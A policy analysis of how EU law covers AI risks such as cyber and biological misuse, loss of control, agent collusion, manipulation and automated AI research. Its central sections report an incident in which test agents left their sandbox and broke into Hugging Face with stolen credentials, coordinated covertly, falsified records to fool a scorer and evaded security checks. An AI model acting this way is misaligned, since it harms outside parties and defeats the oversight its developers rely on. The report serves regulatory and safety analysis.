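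The NIS2 Directive, (EU) 2022/2555, covers organisations in critical sectors such as energy, transport and health, generally those with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. They must manage their cybersecurity risks, including by keeping backups, preparing for incidents and checking their suppliers' security, and they must report significant incidents quickly. NIS2 does not list AI model development as a separate sector.

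The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers makers of software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From 11 December 2027, they must also sell products without known exploitable flaws and fix new ones throughout a support period. An AI application can be such a product, but its maker then has to protect the application from attack, which doesn't stop it from helping people attack other systems. Open-source projects that no one sells have much lighter duties or none, and some of the most widely used software in the world, such as PHP, broadly falls into this group.

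Export controls add limited coverage. Regulation (EU) 2021/821 requires companies to get a licence before sending listed "dual-use" items (those with both civilian and military uses) out of the EU, even electronically. The list includes dangerous pathogens and software specially designed to control hacking tools, but the 2025 version had no entry for general-purpose AI models. An authority can still demand a licence for an unlisted item that may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. However, the controls apply to goods and technology leaving the EU, and most of the leading models come in from the United States. The controls also exempt software and technology in the public domain, which probably includes many freely downloadable models.

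### Biosecurity: the missing check on suppliers

EU law punishes the attacker in biological attacks too. Directive (EU) 2017/541 on terrorism covers developing biological weapons for terrorist purposes, as well as using them. Suppliers are the obvious place to stop an attack earlier, because a person with a model's instructions still needs physical material, and companies sell synthetic DNA to order. A supplier that checks its orders can spot a sequence from a dangerous pathogen and ask why the customer wants it.

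No EU law in force requires all suppliers in the Union to carry out this screening. The European Commission's proposed regulation, the *European Biotech Act* (2025), attributes weak prevention and unfair competition between suppliers to "divergent or absent national rules". IQVIA's *The EU's Biotech Act proposal* (2026) explains that the regulation would make screening mandatory and require suppliers to verify who their customers are and why they need sensitive products. *EU Biotech Act*, by the law firm White & Case, adds that the rules would also cover benchtop machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves, and that an advisory group would monitor new risks, including those from AI models in biology.

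These rules are still some way from adoption. On 16 June 2026, health ministers agreed their position on a companion directive about genetically modified microorganisms and the processing of organs, but held only a first debate on the regulation that contains the biosecurity rules, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. In November, the European Parliament voted on the rules for modified microorganisms, and negotiators planned to meet for the first time on 7 December, according to Save Our Seeds' *GM microbes* (2026). Those talks concern the release of such organisms into the environment, not bioterrorism.

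Screening will not fully prevent misuse, even once it is mandatory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have already outperformed the median human expert at tasks that involve evading screening. Suppliers would have to keep improving their checks as models improve, and a law that required today's methods would soon be out of date.

### An attack on a hospital network

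Suppose a criminal group outside the EU pays for access to an advanced model sold in Europe. The model helps the group find a previously unknown flaw in the remote-access software of a large Belgian hospital network and write ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The hospitals lose access to their patient records for a week and turn ambulances away.

| Stage | Who has a duty | Law | What the law requires |
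|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests and releases the model | Provider of the model | AI Act, Article 55 | Assess how far the model helps with cyberattacks, and reduce the risk |
| The group prepares and launches the attack | The attackers | National law under Directive 2013/40/EU | Refrain from illegal access, interference and attempts at either |
| The flaw comes to light | Maker of the remote-access software | Cyber Resilience Act | Report the exploited flaw within 24 hours of learning of it |
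| The ransomware spreads | Hospital network | National law under NIS2 | Have suitable defences, backups and a plan for continuing care |
| Wards close | Hospital network | National law under NIS2 | Warn the authorities within 24 hours, notify them in more detail within 72 hours, and send a final report within a month of that |

Someone has a duty at every stage of the attack, partly because laws other than the AI Act also apply, but these duties have limits. Article 55 of the AI Act applies only if the provider's model counts as having systemic risk, and it may not apply if the provider never released the model in the EU. If the group had used a downloaded model that did not refuse requests, no provider could have noticed the group preparing the attack. The Cyber Resilience Act does not require the software maker to design its products securely until December 2027. Criminal law deters only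 people who expect to be tried.

The hospital's information about the attack is also poorly connected to the provider's. The hospital must name the likely cause of the incident in its final report, but NIS2 does not require it to find out whether the attackers used an AI model, and the hospital would rarely be able to. The provider may have a record of suspicious requests without knowing which hospital was attacked as a result. The AI Office could judge whether the provider's safeguards were adequate, but only if someone combines the information from both. Liability law separately determines whether the hospital or its patients could claim compensation from the provider.

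If the group had wanted a pathogen instead, the middle of the table would be nearly empty. The supplier of synthetic DNA has roughly the same role as the software maker, but no EU-wide rule requires it to check the order.

### Is the coverage uneven?

*Risk without borders*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, sorts nine kinds of malicious use by how well the AI Act covers them. Only state surveillance gets extensive coverage. Cyber offence is one of four kinds with partial coverage, mainly through older laws that punish attacks however they are carried out. Biological and chemical weapons are among four with no direct coverage, because only the general duties for models with systemic risk apply to them. Elcano sees some logic in this, since legislators saw no reason to repeat prohibitions in other laws. It worries mainly that other countries might copy the Act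 without copying those other laws.

Article 55 of the Act imposes the same duty for biological and cyber risks, and a general duty can bind a company as firmly as a specific one, so Elcano's ranking of biology below cyber offence is hard to defend as a description of the Act. The Code, which Elcano does not discuss, includes both risks on its mandatory list. The vague phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Elcano treats as a weakness of the duties on models, belongs to the rules on AI systems. For models, Article 3(65) refers to reasonably foreseeable negative effects, whatever the provider intended.

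Elcano is nevertheless right that coverage is uneven, mostly because of laws other than the Act. Software makers and victims have their own legal duties on cybersecurity, so they may still prevent serious harm if the model's provider fails to. There will be no comparable safeguard against biological attacks until the EU adopts the screening rules.

Elcano argues that the prospect of prosecution is a weak deterrent when AI makes crimes easier and more tempting, and this objection to relying on criminal law is also strongest for biological attacks. A state can catch a ransomware gang after its first attack and prevent the next, but the first attack with a contagious pathogen may already be a catastrophe. Prevention therefore depends much more on the safeguards that providers build under Article 55, even though the evidence on whether those safeguards are needed, and whether they work, is weaker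 than it is for cyberattacks.

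## Does EU law cover a model that acts outside its developer's control?

An AI model can also cause harm that no person intended. Developers increasingly run models as agents, which work through long tasks on their own by writing code, searching the web and operating other software. Sometimes an agent does things that its developer never asked for and would have forbidden, which researchers call misalignment. They worry that misalignment in more capable models could lead to loss of control, a risk listed in the Code, where people can no longer reliably steer or stop a model.

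### From an overstep to a model nobody can stop

Developers already know the minor cases well. OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that one of its internal models had got around the limits of its sandbox, a virtual computer sealed off from the outside world. According to Fortune (2026), the model had instructions to post some test results in a company chat channel but published them on the code-sharing site GitHub instead. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes a similar surprise at Anthropic. The company learned that its Mythos model had gained access it should not have had when a researcher, having lunch in a park, received an email from the model.

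Incidents like these do little harm as long as staff can switch the model off. The worst case, in which a model keeps running after its developer has tried to stop it, remains hypothetical. An agent that breaks the rules to pass a test has no reason to continue once the test is over. For the worst case to occur, it would have to pursue a goal that outlasts its task, or treat being stopped as an obstacle to finishing. It could treat being stopped as an obstacle even if survival were not one of its goals, for instance if its task had no solution and it kept trying indefinitely.

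The model would also need somewhere to run. A leading model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and runs only on expensive specialised chips. It would have to copy that file to computers outside the company and keep them running, or keep using the company's own computers unnoticed. Finally, people would have to fail to stop it. They might notice too late, or the model might have enough access to undo their attempts to stop it. They might also depend on it so heavily, for example to run hospitals, that switching it off would do serious damage.

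An appendix to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists many of these conditions as possible sources of systemic risk. The list includes the abilities to evade human oversight, plan over long periods and self-replicate, and tendencies to resist changes to goals, seek power and collude with other models. It does not show how likely each one is or which combinations would be dangerous. Until recently, almost all the evidence came from laboratory tests.

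### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and the test's designers suspected that some were impossible. To measure the limits of its models' abilities, OpenAI (2026) ran the test without the filters it uses in its public products and with models that refused fewer requests.

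The trouble began two months earlier, while OpenAI was training new research models. On 12 May, an agent left a note on an internal service asking other agents for a missing file. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began using the service as a message board, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both activities in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the company did not understand what they meant. A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Responders traced the alarm to agents using the message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

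On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded and crashed the internal service. The security team closed some of the openings and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. The people leading this work did not know that agents had been using the board to communicate. OpenAI resumed its security tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

The agents then began looking for help with ExploitGym on other companies' systems. On 9 July, one broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. The next day, another found publicly visible login credentials for Hugging Face accounts online and shared them. The main intrusion into Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July.

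Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unusually automated attacker had broken in. It did not know who was responsible, and neither did OpenAI, which contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Meanwhile, agents were breaking further into OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI started shutting down the tests only after an alert on 19 July. It found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

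OpenAI later published a 37-page technical report. At its request, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, also investigated what the agents had done. Hugging Face carried out its own forensic analysis, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises. Together these investigations give a fairly precise picture of the scale:

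| Extent of the incident | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that used the message board | 1,200 | Forlini |
| Messages on the board | 70,000 | Forlini |
| Agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | Forlini |
| Automated actions over two and a half days | About 17,600 | The Decoder |
| Hugging Face production servers on which agents ran their own code | 41 | Axios |
| Private code repositories that agents downloaded | 4 | Axios |
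| Passwords, keys and other secrets that agents read inside OpenAI | 956 | Axios |
| Accounts that agents used on other online services | 4 | OpenAI |

The immediate damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products. Booth points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more damage.

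An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking. It is about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the break-ins and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. In a separate test on 19 July, a third model used access that earlier agents had left behind to give itself administrator rights inside OpenAI.

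### Why the agents did it

METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The first reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Within hours of meeting on the message board, however, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task without solving it. Many of them reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the code, so they spent most of their effort on fooling it, partly by altering the records of their own actions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the operation gained them nothing.

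Tasks that looked impossible made the problem worse. About 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents responsible also had far more computing power for reasoning than OpenAI's customers can use, and they rarely gave up.

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. Its models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and test code and probed the limits of their tools. This sometimes earned them high scores. For example, one agent that had to recreate a program exploited a flaw to reach the original and copied it. OpenAI concludes that such rewards may have made the model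 more likely to use similar methods in the security tests. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during training, and OpenAI believes this came from exercises that taught agents to work together on shared tasks.

The agents also influenced one another. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not attack a real company's infrastructure, and it paused. When another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

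Some of the conditions for a full loss of control were therefore present in July 2026. Staff failed for weeks to understand what was happening, and the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure. The secrets they read included credentials for the monitoring tool that had flagged their activity. Erasing the message board did not end the activity, because other agents rebuilt it within days. But the agents were still pursuing a test score, and OpenAI's summary describes no attempt to copy a model out of the company or to keep staff from ending the tests. Although OpenAI could no longer direct its agents, there is no sign that it lost the ability to shut them down.

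### The sceptics and their critics

Some commentators think the incident reveals more about OpenAI than about its models. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Higgins (2026) rejects the words "cheating" and "hacking". He argues that OpenAI failed to restrict the agents properly, that they followed a logical path to an outside server, and that much of the press accepted the industry's story about how powerful its products are. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit the safety of nuclear plants, told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed off because it was connected to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often cut such connections physically.

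*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects to the language for a different reason. At least four US state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate subcommittee are looking into the incident. The paper warns that they risk helping OpenAI defend itself if they focus on how the model behaved and neglect how managers set up the test.

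OpenAI's findings support part of this criticism. After the incident, it tested how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but did not use it on the tests that led to the incident. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

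One of the independent investigators replies in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident is a major warning shot and might be the last. The evidence published in August makes Higgins's account hard to accept. The agents' task was to break a particular piece of software, but they used stolen credentials to run code on 41 servers of a company unconnected to the task. Some noted that they probably didn't have permission.

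In July, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune that he saw no sign of scheming, in which a model pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another. But the August reports showed that the agents had falsified records to deceive the scorer. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that they also evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding people. This is deception, though mostly of other software, and it served the same narrow goal of passing the test.

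The missing safeguards make the incident weaker evidence about the products OpenAI sells, but it is still a reason for concern. Suppose an unprotected agent attacked other systems in one run out of ten. If safeguards cut that rate a hundredfold, to one in a thousand, a company that ran a million agents could still expect a thousand attacks. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing company Apollo Research, asks what will happen with much more powerful models if developers cannot contain this one.

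Nguyen and colleagues are right that OpenAI's managers made the decisions that let the incident happen. The test seems to have been badly guarded, but the model also seems to have been misaligned, because a well-aligned model would not have attacked Hugging Face even with weak safeguards.

Outsiders still cannot check some important points. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work. It has not published the instructions it gave the agents. If those instructions encouraged the agents to try anything, the sceptics would have a stronger case.

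Other organisations besides OpenAI have this problem. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged that their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) mentions an incident in the institute's own testing. These cases show that agents from several developers overstep in ways that affect other people. They are much weaker evidence that a model would resist being shut down.

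### How the Act and the Code describe the risk

Legislators anticipated the problem in the AI Act, though rather vaguely. Recital 110 lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that international work has identified. It adds that systemic risks can arise at any point in a model's lifecycle and that they depend on its autonomy and access to tools, both of which an unsupervised agent with an internet connection has. But Article 55, which contains the binding duty, does not mention control.

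The Code's more precise definition covers losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down" a model, so losing one of the three is enough. OpenAI could still shut its agents down in July, but it had not been able to direct them reliably for weeks, so the incident fits the definition. Read literally, the definition would even cover the model that posted its results in the wrong place. Signatories have to separate trivial cases from serious ones when they estimate how likely and how severe the harm is.

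The incident also looks like cyber offence, a separate risk on the Code's list. But the Code describes that risk as "enabling" attacks, which fits a model that helps a criminal better than one that attacks on its own. Because the Code lists loss of control separately, a signatory cannot ignore an attack just because no criminal was involved.

The European Commission's AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The office asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human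 direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents, mainly because OpenAI never released the model that carried out most of the activity. But Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable.

### What the Code asks providers to do about it

Signatories must test a model's propensities as well as its capabilities where these are relevant to the risk. A capability is something the model can do, such as breaking into a server, while a propensity is something it tends to do without being asked. The distinction is especially important for loss of control. ExploitGym measured whether OpenAI's models could break into software, and the incident showed that they would also do it to a bystander.

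The tests must use state-of-the-art methods and include open-ended exploration, so that testers might find behaviour they did not expect. The Code suggests methods such as simulations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the result. Testers must try to keep a model from hiding its abilities. They should usually have at least 20 business days, and independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too.

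A signatory then compares the results with the risk tiers it has defined. It may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. This process repeats until every risk is acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The Code's safeguards would have helped with some of what went wrong at OpenAI, but they fit other parts of the incident badly:

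| What went wrong | Closest part of the Code | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws | Signatories may clean training data or change the model's behaviour | Loosely, as these are only examples of safeguards |
| OpenAI did not monitor the agents' reasoning during the tests | Signatories may monitor a model's inputs and outputs, or make its reasoning more transparent | Loosely, for the same reason |
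| Staff let the tests continue after an alarm | A security team must respond to malicious activity in a timely and effective way | Well |
| Agents left their sandboxes and attacked other companies | Signatories must use sandboxes, or an equivalent, to keep a model from copying itself out | Only in part |

The last row shows a weakness in the Code. The Code treats a model as a possible "insider threat", like a disgruntled employee, which is sensible and fairly unusual for a regulatory document. But its security rules aim to protect the model from theft, leaks and sabotage. A sandbox would therefore serve its purpose under the Code if it kept the weights inside the company, even while agents attacked a hospital. The signatory would still have to address the attack under its general duty to reduce systemic risks to an acceptable level, but the Code's examples of safeguards for that duty do not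 include containment.

The Code also calls for tests like the one that went wrong, in which evaluators use a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible to measure what it can really do. Because such tests are dangerous, the Code requires signatories to protect them with appropriate security measures. A signatory therefore could not excuse an escape by pointing out that it had switched off the safeguards for a test.

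### Complying when the measurements are unreliable

Risk tiers are useful only if a company can tell which tier its model has reached, and that is getting difficult for loss of control. Fortune reports that METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete on its own, but the model attempted to cheat so often that METR could not confidently assess its abilities. A model can appear more capable than it is by cheating, or less capable by deliberately underperforming.

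Propensities are harder still to assess, because they depend on the setting. OpenAI found a more than hundredfold difference between the same kind of model with and without ChatGPT's surrounding software. The Code makes it difficult for a provider to report only the lower figure, because "model" in risk assessment generally covers all versions that contribute to the risk, including those with few or no safeguards. But the Code does not explain how to combine two such different results into one judgement.

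The Code deals with uncertainty mainly through a "safety margin". A signatory must leave room for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, for improvements to the model after the assessment and for safeguards that fail. It must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. The Code does not set the size of the margin, and there are few past assessments of loss of control to learn from. The recitals invoke the precautionary principle, but only as a reason why companies should take current trends into account when they identify risks.

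Signatories also do not have to include propensities in the tiers, so two models that are equally good at hacking could fall into the same tier, even if one stops when a task is impossible and the other attacks a third company. A provider could follow the rule on tiers by relying on capability alone, but it would be ignoring what made the July incident dangerous.

A signatory whose tests are inconclusive can still meet the Code's testing rules, because the Code requires the best available methods, not certainty. But it must determine that the risks are acceptable before it proceeds, so on a plain reading, inconclusive tests are not enough. The signatory also chooses and justifies the criteria for that decision, and under commercial pressure it could choose criteria that its tests can satisfy.

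The more promising way to comply is to rely less on predicting what a model will do. A company that cannot tell whether its agents will attack other systems can assume they might and restrict what they can reach. Since July, OpenAI has isolated its agents more strictly, and it now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models in all training and tests that involve tools. After one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also changing its graders to reward agents for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

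These measures depend on people being able to see what agents are doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than expected. The Code obliges signatories to reassess their safety frameworks when a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable, even if it involved another company's similar model. After July 2026, any developer of comparable agents would struggle to argue that this duty does not apply to it.

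## Does EU law cover harms that build up without a single attacker or accident?

Some large-scale harms would have no specific date, victim or company running the agents, unlike a break-in such as the one at Hugging Face. They would build up from many separate uses of AI, most of them legal and many useful, and people might notice the damage only once it was hard to undo. Four such harms come up often in research on AI risk: agents from different companies that trigger one another's actions, chatbots that shift the beliefs of millions of people, AI research that speeds itself up and concentrates power, and a slow handover of decisions from people to machines.

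### Agents that set each other off

Automated systems can go wrong together even when a test of each one alone would find no fault. This happened in 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same biology textbook. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper, while the other seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first one's. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about 27 percent, and the book reached $23.7 million before anyone stepped in.

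Similar loops have occurred in more important markets. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. US regulators found that one large automated sale started the fall and that high-speed trading programs made it worse by passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch, these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

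The damage can also be slow and almost invisible. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both had adopted it, but not if only one had.

Hacker and colleagues call such failures "multi-model" risks. They expect these failures when banks or public bodies use models that were trained on similar data and make the same mistake at the same time, and when many autonomous agents fail in parallel. In their view, neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act addresses these interactions.

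There is little evidence yet on today's agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents shared stolen credentials and persuaded one another to continue, but they all belonged to one company. An agent built on a modern language model might notice that $23.7 million is an absurd price for a textbook, which a fixed pricing formula cannot do. But such agents can also write to each other, so they could coordinate in ways the booksellers' programs could not.

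Competition law covers only part of this. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" between companies, so it may not cover two programs that independently learn to keep prices high. The Code of Practice lists a model's tendency to collude with other models as a possible source of systemic risk. A signatory can test for this with its own models, but not with its competitors' unreleased ones.

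Financial law comes closer to covering these harms. Directive 2014/65/EU requires stock exchanges to be able to halt trading when prices move too sharply, so the duty falls on the exchange where trading programs interact. AI agents that interact on the open internet have no equivalent of an exchange, and EU law gives no one a general duty to stop them all at once.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

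A chatbot can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it, because its training rewards answers that people like. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company attributed part of the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor answers that agree with the user.

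The best evidence that chatbots can change political views comes from experiments in deliberate persuasion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

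An experiment like this probably overstates the danger in one respect, because the participants heard one side from one chatbot. Outside the laboratory, people also talk to friends and read the news, and rival chatbots may push them in different directions. But even a weak bias could matter if it were consistent. If a chatbot with 45 million users changed the vote of one user in 200, that would be 225,000 votes, and no single conversation would look suspicious.

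At least three sets of EU rules could apply:

| Rule | Who has the duty | What it covers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code's harmful manipulation risk | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Anyone who supplies or professionally uses an AI system | Manipulative techniques that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover |
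| Digital Services Act | The largest platforms and search engines | Effects of the service on elections, fundamental rights, minors and well-being, among others | 6 percent of worldwide turnover |

The Code defines harmful manipulation as "enabling the strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour. "Strategic" suggests that someone has a plan, such as a party or foreign government using the model to win an election. Google seems to understand the risk that way too, since its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers harmful manipulation in the chapter on misuse. A chatbot that slowly makes its users more extreme because they enjoy being agreed with fits this definition poorly. A signatory would have to identify this risk through the Code's procedure for unlisted risks, where damage to public mental health is one of the examples.

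Article 5 is stricter and depends less on intent. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they impair people's ability to make informed decisions and lead them to decisions they would not otherwise have made. The ban applies even if nobody intended this effect, and recital 29 includes harms that accumulate over time. But the harm must be significant for a person or group. A regulator could probably show this for a chatbot that talks vulnerable people out of taking their medicine. It would be much harder to say who was harmed, and by which technique, if a chatbot shifted a whole electorate by half a percentage point.

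The Digital Services Act is a better fit because it covers the effects of a whole service. Hacker and colleagues point out that it also does not require the risk to be specific to the most advanced models. The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI chatbot under the law (Schumacher 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). That day's designations brought the total to 28 services, according to a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

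OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties for ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It must then assess and mitigate systemic risks from ChatGPT and its algorithms, pay for yearly independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data. That access could matter most for slow manipulation, since outsiders need to see patterns across many conversations to detect it. But lawmakers wrote the Act for services that spread content among users, and most conversations with ChatGPT are private. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect that only the Commission's supervision will settle many of the open questions.

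Competing chatbots with fewer than 45 million users in the EU escape these duties, even if together they reach more people than ChatGPT.

### AI that does AI research

AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. If each better model speeds up research on the next, progress could keep accelerating, which is known as recursive self-improvement. This could leave less time to test each model before the next arrives, and give a lasting advantage to whoever is ahead.

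OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In October 2026, its agents, working without human help, completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for customers.

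In the same month, Google DeepMind reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. It found that agents were automating some parts of the work but that people remained involved.

These results are compatible, because OpenAI counted tasks and Google DeepMind looked at the whole process. Suppose a project consisted only of two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents finished 46 percent of them instantly. People would still have to do the other 54 percent, so the project would go at most 1.85 times as fast (1 divided by 0.54). In real projects, researchers also spend time waiting for chips and deciding what to try. OpenAI similarly says in its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), that the work hardest to automate takes up a growing share of researchers' time and becomes the bottleneck. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had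 needed at least one human intervention.

The strongest evidence that the whole process is speeding up comes from Anthropic. After 11 weeks there, the research organisation METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

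Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the reason was that the information could accelerate other developers.

People who have read the same findings also disagree about how close the danger is. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it defines as progress, plausibly due to AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed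 that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, although the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical about self-improvement. Google DeepMind's position has become harder to read. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress, in an interview reported in late November (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He may be using the term more loosely than the October report did. Better data may not settle the matter soon, because the capabilities in question "are getting harder to measure", according to the full title of METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

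Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown in AI development. OpenAI also acknowledged that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

### From faster research to concentrated power

Faster research concentrates power only if some companies speed up much more than others. A company that improved its models at twice its rivals' pace would gain a year's lead every year. It could also keep its best model for its own researchers, an advantage The Rundown AI notes in its coverage of OpenAI's figures. Anthropic's reason for the redactions suggests that it takes this advantage seriously. But so far several companies appear to be speeding up at once, which may widen their lead over everyone else without giving any one of them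 control.

Political power could also become concentrated through an AI-enabled coup. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could replace these people and so remove an obstacle to seizing power. No one has carried out such a coup. Much of the argument depends on who gives future models instructions and how obedient those models are, since a model that obeyed its developer perfectly would increase the danger.

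The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, but its four specified risks include neither automated research nor concentration of power. Google deals with automated research in its chapter on loss of control, which suits the risk that nobody controls the models but is a poor fit for the risk that a single company has firm control of them. Companies also do most of this research with models they have not released, and it is disputed whether the Act applies to those models.

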